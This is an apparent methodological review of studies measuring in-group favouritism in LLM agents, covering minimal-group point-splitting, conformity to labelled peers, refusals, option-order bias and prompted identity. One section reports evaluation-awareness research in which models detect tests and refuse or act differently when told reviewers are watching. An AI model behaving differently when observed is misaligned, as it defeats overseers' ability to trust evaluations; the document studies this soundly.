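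However, the fall from 6 to 2 makes the change look bigger than it is. An agent that keeps points has fewer to hand out, so the gap between the recipients shrinks even if it divides the rest just as unequally. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. In the phrase-by-phrase test they kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6. The in-group recipient therefore got roughly 4.3 of the remaining six points, or 72 percent, compared with 80 percent when agents gave away all ten points in an 8 to 2 split. Agents still favoured their group less when they could have kept the points themselves, but by this measure the difference is modest.

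### What agents learn from one another

In the costless version, ten rounds of history added little on most models, partly because the label alone had already brought some close to the maximum. In the costly version, history added between 3.5 and 8 points on eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models. The effect grew with the number of rounds, although GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna were close to their limit after two. History also increased favouritism towards newcomers who had a group label but had never played, for example by 3.5 points in GPT-4.1 mini.

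These figures also depend on how many points the agents give away. On all but two of the OpenAI models, agents with a history kept at most 2.8 points. If an agent first gives 3 points to its own group and 1 to the other, and later gives away all ten as 7.5 and 2.5, its favouritism (the difference between the two amounts) rises from 2 to 5, although its relative preference has not changed.

Chen's scripted histories avoid this problem, because they can reverse the direction of favouritism as well as change its size. Chen replaced the real log with an invented one. In the polarised script, each group favours itself; in the egalitarian script, everyone divides points equally; and in the counter-norm script, the agent's own group favours the other group. The table shows the results for six of the eighteen models, alongside the label effects from the earlier tests.

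| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | Polarised script | Egalitarian script | Counter-norm script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

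Favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points on every model after an egalitarian history, and negative on every model after the counter-norm history, meaning that the models favoured the other group. This suggests that they have no strong fixed disposition to favour their own group, because a model with one should have kept doing so when everyone else was fair and resisted favouring the other group.

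The average of a model's scores under the polarised and counter-norm scripts gives a rough estimate of any fixed leaning that remains. If the scripts are mirror images, copying them should produce equal and opposite scores, which cancel out, while a fixed leaning would push both scores in the same direction. The estimate is between −0.6 and +0.6 for all fifteen OpenAI models, +0.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and −1.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, a slight leaning towards the other group. These results make strong built-in favouritism towards the assigned group unlikely, although they assume that a leaning and an observed norm simply add together, which may not be true near the ends of the scale.

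### Copying a norm or returning a favour?

Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. But an agent whose group favours itself also receives more from its own group, so it might be repaying generous individuals instead. The labels were hidden in these scripted tests, but the agent could recognise the two recipients by their code names and look up how each had treated it.

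Another script tests the two explanations against each other. The groups favour themselves as before, but the particular in-group recipient has always been stingy to the agent, and the out-group recipient has always been generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous out-group recipient, GPT-5.6 Terra by 8.9 points. Terra's result was almost the same under the counter-norm, so individuals' records seem to determine its choice when it has them. The four smallest models still favoured their own group.

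Repayment cannot explain all of the favouritism. GPT-4.1 mini favoured its group by 5.1 points when the log contained only its own past choices, so it had nothing to repay. It apparently continued a pattern that it treated as its own.

Chen also had agents suffer a betrayal, in which two members of their own group targeted them for five rounds while the rest went along with it. On twelve of the fifteen models, agents then gave much less to uninvolved members of their group, mostly keeping the points for themselves instead. Favouritism recovered most when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the culprits. In later rounds, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism was 2.3 points with no remedy, 6.1 after the culprits apologised, 6.9 after they returned the points and 9.3 after the reprimand. A reprimand gives the victim no points, so its advantage over getting the points back is easier to explain as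 a signal of what the group approves of than as repayment. Chen ran only six societies for each remedy, and different societies got different remedies, but the reprimand worked best on fourteen of the fifteen models.

The conformity explanation failed one test. Chen expected agents to become more generous to the whole group after one member won a prize and shared it with the group, but this had almost no effect except on the two smallest models. Chen suggests that agents infer norms from repeated behaviour rather than single acts. This is reasonable, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

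### Hidden labels and fresh names

After ten rounds, agents still favoured their own group when Chen hid the group labels. This was almost entirely because they recognised individuals whose past behaviour they could look up in the log, not because they had formed a lasting loyalty to the group. When Chen gave the same two recipients new random code names but left the old names in the log, the agents could no longer connect the recipients to their records. Favouritism then disappeared on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models and fell from 6.6 points to 0.1 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

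With the labels visible, new names hardly changed the score, which moved by 0.4 points or less on eleven models and by no more than 1.4 on the others. So a label is enough for an agent to apply what it has learned about a group to someone it cannot identify. This is also the best evidence that the history effect involves groups, because the agent had no personal record to reward or punish. It also means that deleting a group's name does not make a test blind if the model can infer from some other detail who belongs to which group.

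Changing an agent's group produced a similar result. Chen told agents that they had moved to a new group, then had them divide points between two strangers, one from the old group and one from the new. Agents on fourteen of the fifteen models favoured the new group, those on GPT-5.6 Terra by 9.8 points. Yet when Chen offered agents a free transfer to another group, including a richer one, those on eight models never accepted and those on six others accepted at most 10 percent of the time. Many explained that their fellow members had supported them.

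### The models that split evenly

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship when Chen ran the tests, gave 5 points to each side in 590 of 592 replies after ordinary rounds of play. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost as consistent. But when a scripted history showed each group favouring itself, Astra and Sonnet favoured their own group too, by 5.6 and 5.7 points respectively. Their fairness in ordinary play was partly a response to the other agents, since every agent opened with an even split and so saw only even splits from the others.

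They also relied on different evidence than the older models did. Astra's favouritism was 5.0 points when it saw only what others had done, but 0.2 when it saw only its own supposed past choices. For Sonnet the figures were 3.6 and 1.6. Chen calls Astra a pure conformist. Repaying generosity would explain its scores about as well, because it favoured the generous outsider by 7.5 points even though the norm around it was to favour one's own group. In a separate experiment, Chen had the other group persecute Astra's. Astra reported identifying more with its own group, but it treated members it had never met exactly as before.

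Claude Opus 5.5 showed a different pattern, copying generosity to the other group (−3.2) and repaying a generous outsider (−4.0) but barely copying favouritism towards its own group (0.8). Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favour its own group. Anthropic may have trained the model to avoid discriminating, but Chen's tests cannot show whether it did, or whether an even split comes from a general habit of fairness or from recognising a famous experiment.

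### Other allocation experiments

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Zongwei Wang and colleagues came closer to Tajfel's original procedure. They randomly divided 64 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and with profiles as pupils at the same school, into two equal groups. Each agent then chose columns from 13-column matrices like Tajfel's. The agents received no points from their own choices, but the researchers told them in the prompt that their final outcomes depended on how others treated them.

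In one matrix, nearly every column split 24 points between two recipients. The first column gave 18 to the in-group and 6 to the out-group, and the middle column gave 12 to each. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the model's average choice was close to the middle. When they came from different groups, the average was column 4.2, or roughly 15 points to 9, a gap of about 2.4 points in every ten. Chen's costless label effect for the same model was 2.7. The two teams used different prompts and response sheets, so this close agreement suggests that the costless effect is real on this model, whatever the explanation.

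The other two matrices let agents take points away. In one, the left end gave the in-group recipient 19 points and took 14 from the out-group recipient, and the average choice was column 2.8, close to that end. In the other, which took about two points from the out-group for each point the in-group gained, the average was column 4.7. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the out-group loses when agents favour the in-group. The combined total may also have influenced the choices, since the left end of the first matrix gives a higher total than the middle (5 points against −4), while the left end of the second gives a lower one (−9 against 0). Unlike Tajfel's best-known matrix, none of the three matrices can separate a preference for more in-group points from a preference for a larger lead over the out-group, because moving left increases both.

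The effect disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. Average choices were then between columns 6.7 and 7.0 on all three matrices. Wang and colleagues think that training has given the model a norm of treating people fairly, which it does not apply to other AI agents. The size of a label effect depends on who is in the out-group, so a result from one pair of groups may not hold for another.

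In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) makes the strongest claim for the power of labels. Lee ran simulations in which 20 agents interacted for 500 turns. On each turn, an agent met a random partner and chose whether to compliment, criticise, cooperate with or gossip to that partner, offer an alliance, or remain neutral. Half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to a group called Tilon. Lee used six small open models, from families such as Qwen, Llama and Mistral, and ran each condition 20 times.

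Each agent had a trust score for every other agent, which ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. When the partner's label was hidden, the average difference in trust between the two groups stayed below 0.008. When it was visible, agents ended up trusting their own group more than the other, by between 0.014 and 0.100. Qwen3, the model with the largest effect, complimented its own group about 15 percentage points more often, cooperated with it about 16 points more often, and was neutral to the other group 30 points more often. Hostile acts did not become more common, so an auditor who only counted insults would miss the favouritism.

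The near-zero result with hidden labels was almost guaranteed, since an agent that does not know its partner's group can hardly discriminate by it. The trust scores also magnify small differences in treatment. A compliment raises each agent's trust in the other by 0.15, and the next prompt gives the model the updated scores. Lee calculated that under these rules each percentage point of difference in treatment produces a trust difference of about 0.012 after 500 turns. How often agents are kind to each group is therefore a better measure of the model's favouritism than accumulated trust.

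Lee concludes that a visible label is enough to trigger favouritism, which seems to contradict Chen's finding that labels do little on their own once agents must give something up to help others. The results probably differ mainly because Lee's agents lost nothing by complimenting others or being kind to everyone, so most of the experiment resembles Chen's task in which giving required no sacrifice. When Lee limited each agent to cooperating or offering an alliance in only two of every ten turns, favouritism did not rise on any model, and Qwen3's fell from 0.100 to 0.062. That is what one would expect from Chen's results, although the limit also turned many intended acts of cooperation into neutral ones, which would reduce measured favouritism anyway. Lee's design also does not separate the effect of the label from that of the agents' history, because their trust scores carry that history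 into every decision.

In one of Lee's checks, the instructions explicitly described group loyalty and competition. Four of the six models then favoured their own group less consistently than under the neutral prompt, which is some evidence against the view that models simply act out a role the prompt suggests. Three of these four had become so complimentary to everyone that they had little room left to discriminate.

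### Whose answers does a model believe?

Dividing points has no right answer, so a model has no strong reason to ignore the labels. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used questions with correct answers. They told a model that it belonged to Group Blue, showed it seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer, and counted how often it switched from its own answer to theirs. They tested twelve open models on nine tasks, which ranged from comparing line lengths to answering university-level questions.

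| Who gives the wrong answer | From the model's own group | From the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green participants | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Participants from the same or another model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human participants | 17.4% | 11.8% |

Without group labels, models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. With labels, they adopted wrong answers from the other group less often, and from their own group only slightly more often. But the unlabelled prompt doesn't mention groups, and mentioning them might make models less likely to adopt anyone's answer. The gap of about 12 points between Blue and Green avoids this problem because both prompts mention groups. Swapping the colours changed the results by less than one percentage point, so a preference for blue doesn't explain the effect.

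Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the effect. Their conformity was then 6.7 percent without labels, 8.0 percent with a Blue majority and 4.8 percent with a Green one. But in Chen's task where only the labels distinguished the options, the OpenAI reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had label effects of 4.5 and 8.2 points. Perhaps reasoning reduces label effects much more when there is a correct answer to find.

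Soffer and colleagues found a label effect even with no shared history and with accuracy at stake, which Chen's explanation, conformity to observed behaviour, does not account for. Both results can be right, because an agent gives less unequally when it has something to lose, while a label can still affect how much weight it puts on someone's word. Chen's conclusion that a bare label does little therefore applies to sharing points but may not apply to judgement.

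In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested whether models put group loyalty before truth, but with personas instead of arbitrary labels. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B descriptions of fictional people, then generated one peer who resembled the model's persona and another who did not. Each peer argued for a different wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly on its own. All three models adopted the similar peer's answer more often, and the difference grew as the personas became less alike. When only one peer spoke, models still accepted the same wrong answer more often from the similar peer. Removing the descriptions brought the difference close to zero.

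These peers have occupations, interests and personalities, so their groups are not minimal. A model asked to play a person might reasonably portray someone who trusts people like themselves, and a peer written to be as different as possible might also seem less competent on a particular question. Removing the descriptions rules out both explanations. The study is good evidence that similarity affects persuasion, but weaker evidence that group membership alone does. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored the dissimilar peer even when that peer was right, which is harder to justify.

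Model families, such as Qwen or Gemma, are more natural groups because developers increasingly combine models from several companies in one system. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) placed 9 to 25 agents from up to five families in games where they had to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude. When family names were visible, the agents split into factions by family, although no agent gained from supporting its own family. This happened in all 24 experiments with family labels and in none of the 12 without them. With the labels, the average success rate fell from 96 percent to 81 percent.

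The researchers also shuffled the names, so that a Qwen model might be told it was a Gemma model among other Gemmas. Factions formed along the announced names, and they also formed when colours replaced the family names. Lehr and colleagues had similarly found that a model's preference for itself follows the name in its prompt. An agent choosing among equally good candidates might use a shared label without any wider preference for its group, so factions alone don't establish in-group favouritism. They do show that a label with no penalty attached can have practical consequences, in this case preventing a group from reaching a decision.

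### How much can one result show?

Chen treats each society as a single observation because its members share a history, and each condition has between four and eight societies. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the average with eight societies, and about 1.6 with four, so a small experiment can easily miss a moderate effect. GPT-4.1 mini's history effect in the costless task was 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.7, so the true effect could be zero or nearly 2 points. Astra's null result is much more certain because its answers hardly varied.

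The results depend partly on the prompt's wording, and running more societies with the same prompt would not reveal this. When Chen reworded the prompt in four ways, the label effect in the costless task changed by 3 to 5 points, and calling the groups "teams" raised it to the maximum of 10 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Rewriting the costly prompt as plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.8 points to −0.1. The label effect in the costly task stayed small under every wording, and Astra split evenly throughout. Chen did not repeat the rewording test on the Claude models, so their even splits were observed under only one wording.

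A positive result in the task where the model gives up nothing by favouring its group therefore shows that the labels changed its choices under that prompt, but not that it would give anything up for its group. A difference of 2 points between two models could come from the wording alone. To claim a stable preference, a tester would need to find it across several wordings and when the model has to give something up. If the agents have already interacted, the tester also has to report what the agents saw, since the same model can favour either side depending on its history.

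An even split shows only that the label did not change the allocation in that setting, and Astra shows how quickly this can change when the model sees others take sides. Dividing ten points is also a coarse measure. A model with a slight preference may still answer 5 and 5 every time, whereas a single indivisible prize would force it to choose. If the model also refuses some questions, as *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found in this task, the even splits may describe only the cases it answered.

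## Is the model showing a bias or recognising a famous experiment?

The boys in Tajfel's study could not have heard of the minimal-group experiment, because nobody had run it before. Language models learn from text that includes textbooks and papers describing the experiment and its result. A model may therefore favour its own group because participants in this experiment usually do. It may divide the points evenly because its developer trained it not to discriminate and the task is obviously about discrimination, or it may refuse to take part. Any resulting favouritism score may be weak evidence of how the model treats groups in ordinary use.

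Models can often identify an experiment from its instructions. The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) covers 576 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour. When shown the instructions, six recent models correctly identified what a study was investigating 65.2 percent of the time. *CogGym* (2026) asked models for the exact title of the paper behind an experiment. Proprietary models gave the right title 3.26 percent of the time and open models 0.11 percent, and recognising the paper did not seem to affect how closely their answers matched human data. Both results are believable, since recognising a type of experiment is much easier than recalling a title.

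Models can act on their knowledge of a test as well as identify it, at least when the test is a questionnaire. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models could recall the questions and scoring rules of widely used psychological inventories and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

Showing that recognition produced a particular result is harder. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated a simulation of balance theory, which predicts, for example, that two people with a common enemy will become friends. When the prompt listed everyone's relationships, 60.7 percent of the resulting triangles were balanced. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4 percent. The researchers mostly attribute the fall to agents no longer recognising the theory. But the agents also knew less about who liked whom, which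 would make balance less likely anyway.

### What happens when the prompt names the experiment?

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only whether the prompt named the experiment. Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, covers five classic experiments, each in a textbook version and an invented version with the same structure. For minimal groups, the textbook version used Klee and Kandinsky groups, and the invented version used nonsense names and an explicit coin flip. The model had no persona, an agreeable one or a disagreeable one. Bose ran 160 trials of the minimal-group task in each of twelve conditions.

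Naming the experiment made the biggest difference in Solomon Asch's conformity task, where several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority when the prompt did not name the experiment, but followed it 83.3 percent of the time when the prompt included the name. The model sometimes gave the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway. Two Llama models almost never conformed, with or without the name.

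Bose does not call this proof of recognition, because the prompt mentioned the "Asch conformity experiment" and the word "conformity" may have worked as an instruction. Bose proposes giving the model the wrong name for the experiment, to see whether its behaviour follows the name or the task, but has not run this test. Naming the experiment also made little or no difference in two of the other experiments, so it does not always lead a model to reproduce a famous result.

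Bose ran the minimal-group task only on gpt-oss-120B, and the main finding was how often it refused to divide the points:

| Groups | Study named? | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Klee and Kandinsky | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Both personas kept refusals below 5 percent, although they describe opposite temperaments. Perhaps any identity would have this effect. Bose suggests testing this with a name alone.

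Without a persona, naming the study increased refusals for the real-sounding groups and reduced them for the invented ones. Bose explains this by saying that when the groups are obviously fictional, the name makes it clear that the task is a harmless exercise. This doesn't explain why the name increased refusals for Klee and Kandinsky, since dividing points between admirers of two painters is hardly more harmful than dividing them between invented groups. Even if the 160 trials were independent, each change is only a little more than twice its standard error, so it may not recur in another model.

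When the model did answer in the named trials, it favoured its own group. With no persona or the agreeable one, its group's lead was 21 to 25 percent of the points in the textbook version and 13 to 15 percent in the invented one. With the disagreeable persona, the lead was about 8 percent. Bose compares these figures with a human lead of about 35 percent, which seems too high for Tajfel's procedure. The boys Tajfel tested gave their own group an average lead of 13 to 22 percent, so by that standard the model was about as biased as they were.

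The smaller lead in the invented version might suggest that the model was partly recalling a famous result. The lead might also be smaller because the model was told that a coin flip decided the invented groups. People also discriminate less when they know that groups were assigned by chance.

Chen has another argument against recall. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, agents favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so, and Chen points out that an agent reciting minimal-group theory would not behave this way. This is a good argument when agents have a history to copy, although conformity is also a textbook finding that they could be reciting. It doesn't apply to the models that favoured their group from the label alone, because they had no history.

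### How refusals create or hide favouritism

Suppose a tester asks a model to divide ten points between its own group and another group, 100 times in each of three conditions. When the model favours its own group, it gives that group 8 points and the other 2, which scores 6. Otherwise it splits the points evenly, which scores 0. Suppose also that it refuses only when it would have favoured its own group.

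| Condition | Times it would favour its group | Refusals | Average without refusals | Average of its actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 1.2 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 25 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The model's tendency to favour its own group is the same in A and B and twice as strong in C, but its answers make it look fairer in B than in A, and equally fair in A and C. If it had instead refused when it would otherwise have split evenly, its favouritism would look too strong instead of too weak.

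Leaving out refusals is safe only if they are unrelated to what the model would have answered, and the remaining answers cannot reveal whether that is true. The tester can, however, report the lowest and highest averages that the refusals allow. If *r* is the share of refusals, *m* is the average of the answers and *M* is the largest possible score, then

lowest average = (1 − *r*) × *m* − *r* × *M*

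highest average = (1 − *r*) × *m* + *r* × *M*

With ten points to divide, *M* is 10. The average in A is still 1.2, but the average could be anywhere from −2.0 to 2.0 in B and from −1.6 to 3.4 in C. The tester therefore cannot tell which condition produces the most favouritism. Sampling error would add to this uncertainty.

For Bose's results, the same calculation gives a range of −7 to 43 percent for the model's average lead for its own group when the prompt named the study, used Klee and Kandinsky groups and gave no persona. Even the direction of that lead is therefore uncertain. With the agreeable persona, the model rarely refused, and the lead was at least 18.5 percent in the textbook version and at most 17.8 percent in the invented one. Refusals alone therefore cannot explain the difference between the two versions, though sampling error still might.

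Adding a persona to every prompt might reduce refusals, but it could also change the preference being measured. Bose's disagreeable persona reduced favouritism. The agreeable one described someone who values group harmony highly, which a model could take as a reason to favour its group. It is better to test with and without a persona and report refusals for each.

Testers also have to count refusals correctly. Bose's software at first recorded them as unreadable answers, because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones. Reading some of the rejected answers is an easy way to catch this sort of mistake.

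### Order, letters and the middle of the scale

Some patterns in a model's answers have nothing to do with groups. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a preference for a letter, such as A, from a preference for a position, such as last. Some of the models tested avoided option D, but D was always last, so they could have been avoiding either the letter or the position. Varying letters and positions independently would separate the two effects.

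These habits can be strong. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67 percent of the time. The researchers removed this bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt.

Rating scales have a similar problem. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the order of the answers moved average ratings by about a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That is enough to turn a slightly unfavourable rating of a country (2.6) into a slightly favourable one (3.4). To correct for this, the researchers reversed the scale in half of the samples, then converted those answers back before averaging.

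On Tajfel's matrices, a constant shift towards the left-hand columns cancels out of the pull of maximum difference but counts twice in the pull of profit. If a model always chose two columns too far left, its score for the pull of profit would be 4 points too low, unless the tester also reversed the columns.

Even after correcting for order, a tester may misinterpret a model's answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) notes that a model can give the same wrong answer in every order.

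An even split may reflect a habit of choosing the safe middle. *QSTN* (2025), a tool for giving questionnaires to language models, can remove the middle category from a scale. An allocation task can similarly rule out an even split by having the model divide 11 points in whole numbers, so that one recipient must get at least 6. A single answer would mean little, because the model has to favour somebody. But over many runs with the group labels exchanged, a model with no preference should give each group the larger share about half the time.

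Written answers can also hide a preference that is visible in the probabilities. Suppose a model gives an even split a probability of 60 percent. At a temperature near zero it will write "5 and 5" every time, whether the other 40 percent is divided equally between splits that favour each group or all goes to splits that favour its own. But research cited in *SCOPE* (2025) found probabilities more sensitive than written answers to the position of the options, and they can mislead if the model would have refused to answer. A tester who can read the probabilities should report them alongside the written answers, including how much probability falls outside the permitted answers. If a company's interface returns only text, the tester has to rely on repeated runs with the options in every order.

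### Do models behave differently in tests?

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the internal activity of six open models to score how much a prompt resembled a real conversation. At the best layer of each model, the score ranked a real conversation above a test question more than 70 percent of the time, versus 50 percent by chance. But another model found no signs of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9 percent of the six models' replies.

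That second figure depends heavily on the scoring. When Heidari and colleagues had the judge score replies from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 3, more than half of the post-trained Olmo models' replies scored above zero. So it is unclear how often models reveal that they have noticed a test.

Models may also be detecting the format of a test rather than its purpose. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B appeared to distinguish tests from ordinary use 64 percent of the time, but this fell to about chance (49 percent) in an experiment that controlled for format. A model could still identify Tajfel's matrices as a test by their format, because few ordinary requests look like them.

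The evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that telling Claude Opus 4.7 that safety researchers were about to review its response made it 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while the same message made Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made harmful actions more likely. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1 percent between settings. It also cites evidence that models that mention being in a test do not behave very differently as a result.

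Most of this research is about dangerous requests, so it doesn't show that awareness makes models divide points evenly. In a more relevant study of social judgements, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had people and eleven models rate fictional individuals, for instance as applicants to rent a home. People rated transgender applicants lower than other applicants, while most of the post-trained models rated transgender women slightly higher than men who were not transgender. But the models gave stereotyped answers on a separate benchmark of questions that didn't give enough information to answer them.

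Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger the socially desirable answers that models learn in post-training. This is probably part of the explanation, but a base version of Mistral also rated transgender women higher, and the two tests also differ in ways other than how openly they mention groups. If they are right, a model could treat two groups equally when a prompt puts them side by side and still favour one of them elsewhere.

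An even split is still informative if the model recognises the experiment, because a model that is fair whenever it can see the groups will also be fair to real users when the groups are visible. It may not be fair when the groups are less obvious. To check, a tester can show the model one recipient at a time, in a routine request such as setting a bonus, and mention the person's group only in passing. The tester then compares the awards across many separate conversations, so that no single prompt reveals the comparison. The tester can also repeat the original task with and without a sentence announcing a test. If the split is even only when the prompt announces a test or puts the groups side by side, it is a reaction to that setting, and the tester should not report it as a general absence of favouritism.

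## Can a test built on arbitrary groups reveal favouritism towards a real nation, language or culture?

Suppose a tester has dealt with recognition, refusals and option order, and a model still gives more points to Blue whenever the prompt puts it in the Blue group. Whether that says anything about how it treats China or France depends on why Tajfel could call such a result favouritism. The reasoning has four steps:

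1. Chance decided which group each boy was in, including the boy making the awards.
2. On average, therefore, no difference between the groups could justify unequal awards.
3. For the same reason, a general liking for the name Klee would have helped the boys' own group about as often as it hurt it.
4. If the boys still gave more to their own group on average, they did so because it was theirs.

The first three steps fail for Qwen and China. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, was not assigned to China at random, and real countries differ, so a higher rating for China might be accurate. Even if it is inaccurate, models from every country might share the error, in which case it has nothing to do with where Alibaba is based. Qwen may still favour China because its developer is based there, but a gap between its ratings of two countries does not establish this as a gap between the Klee and Kandinsky groups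 does.

The two kinds of favouritism could also have separate causes. A model could favour Blue because it has learned to side with whatever group the prompt puts it in, without preferring any country. Favouritism towards a country could instead come from flattering accounts of it in the training text, and a model with that bias could still split points evenly between Blue and Green. So neither the even splits that Chen found in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 nor the lopsided splits of older models are evidence of how those models treat the United States compared with other countries.

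### What carries over to real countries

Matrices in which putting a recipient ahead reduces what they receive are, if anything, more useful with countries than with colours. If a model divides a fixed sum and gives more to a recipient in a poorer country, it may be responding to need. Need cannot explain the choice if the model can put that recipient ahead only by giving them less than they could have had.

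Code numbers still help, but they hide less about a recipient than they did in Bristol. A boy learned almost nothing about a recipient from the words "Klee group", whereas a model can connect "from France" with everything it has learned about France.

Invented groups can serve as a baseline. If Qwen chooses China over the United States, that choice alone doesn't show whether it favours China or disfavours the United States. To find out, a tester can compare each with an invented country, which the model cannot have read about. Qwen favours China if it rates China above the invented country and the United States level with it, and disfavours the United States if it rates China level and the United States below. However, a model might rate any unfamiliar country lower, so the tester should also check whether a few real countries with no connection to the developer rate above the invented one.

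Random assignment seems to be the hardest part of Tajfel's method to keep, because a tester can't randomise where a company built a model. The tester can still randomise what the prompt says about the model's origin.

### Assigning an identity at random

Lehr and colleagues did this in 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the main design, one line in the system prompt gave the model either its true identity or a rival's, such as "You are Gemini Flash, a large language model trained by Google." The model then paired the two names with eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words. The researchers ran 240 queries with each version of the line, each in a new session, so the two sets of answers should differ only because of that line and chance.

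The score is the share of pairings that favour the model's true name, either by linking it to a pleasant word or by linking the rival to an unpleasant one. A score of 50 percent means no preference. If *T* is the score with the true identity and *F* the score with the false one, then

effect of the identity line = *T* − *F*

leftover lean towards the true name = (*T* + *F*) / 2 − 50

| Model tested | Rival | *T* | *F* | Effect of the line | Leftover lean |
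|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% | 94 | −3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% | 43 | +27 |
| Llama 3.3 | Qwen | 64.3% | 6.3% | 58 | −15 |
| Qwen3 | Llama | 99.1% | 31.8% | 67 | +15 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Mistral | 95.8% | 60.6% | 35 | +28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek | 91.3% | 39.3% | 52 | +15 |

The line had a large effect on all six models, and the false identity reversed the preference in all but Gemini and DeepSeek. Gemini's preference did reverse when the rival was Claude, falling from 89.5 percent to 11.8 percent.

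Any lasting preference for a model's real maker would show up in the leftover leans. Llama and Qwen took the test with the same pair of names, and both leaned towards Qwen by about 15 points. That looks like a shared preference for the name Qwen, with no sign that either model favours its maker. DeepSeek and Mistral, by contrast, each leaned towards its own name. Training may have given them that preference, or they may not have fully accepted the false identity.

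Gemini's results suggest that the second explanation is a serious possibility. Lehr and colleagues also had Gemini pair the names with words such as "me" and "mine", to see which name it treated as its own. After a prompt that called it Claude, Gemini linked itself with its real name in only 4 percent of pairings. After a prompt that called it ChatGPT, it did so in 44 percent, so it had only partly adopted that false identity. The researchers did not run this check on DeepSeek or Mistral. The leans are also rough estimates, because scores near 0 or 100 percent have little room to move.

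The clearest results come from an invented model, Kingo, and its invented maker, Ramp AI. GPT-4o, when the prompt called it Kingo, favoured Kingo over GPT in 99.9 percent of pairings and Ramp AI over OpenAI in all of them. For Gemini, the figures were about 95 percent for Kingo and 80 percent for Ramp AI. Because Ramp AI does not exist, neither model can have learned to favour it in training.

Mentioning a name in the prompt was not enough to make GPT-4o favour it. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was *not* ChatGPT, in three different wordings, it favoured GPT in 42 to 50 percent of pairings, compared with 94 percent when told that it was ChatGPT. They didn't try "You are not Kingo", which would have been a useful addition because the model could have got that name only from the prompt. Gemini still favoured its own name in 77 to 87 percent of pairings when told that it was not Gemini.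 But with no system prompt it usually named Google as the company that had trained it, so the denial may not have removed what it had already learned about its identity.

Lehr and colleagues also argue that the models are not merely playing a role. If they were, an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" should change the role. With this instruction, GPT-4o's score under its true identity fell only from 94 to 84 percent, and Gemini's hardly changed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysis leaves out refusals, the replies in which the instruction worked best. The task requires a name after every word, so refusing is one of the few ways to be neutral. GPT-4o refused 65 times with this instruction and almost never without it.

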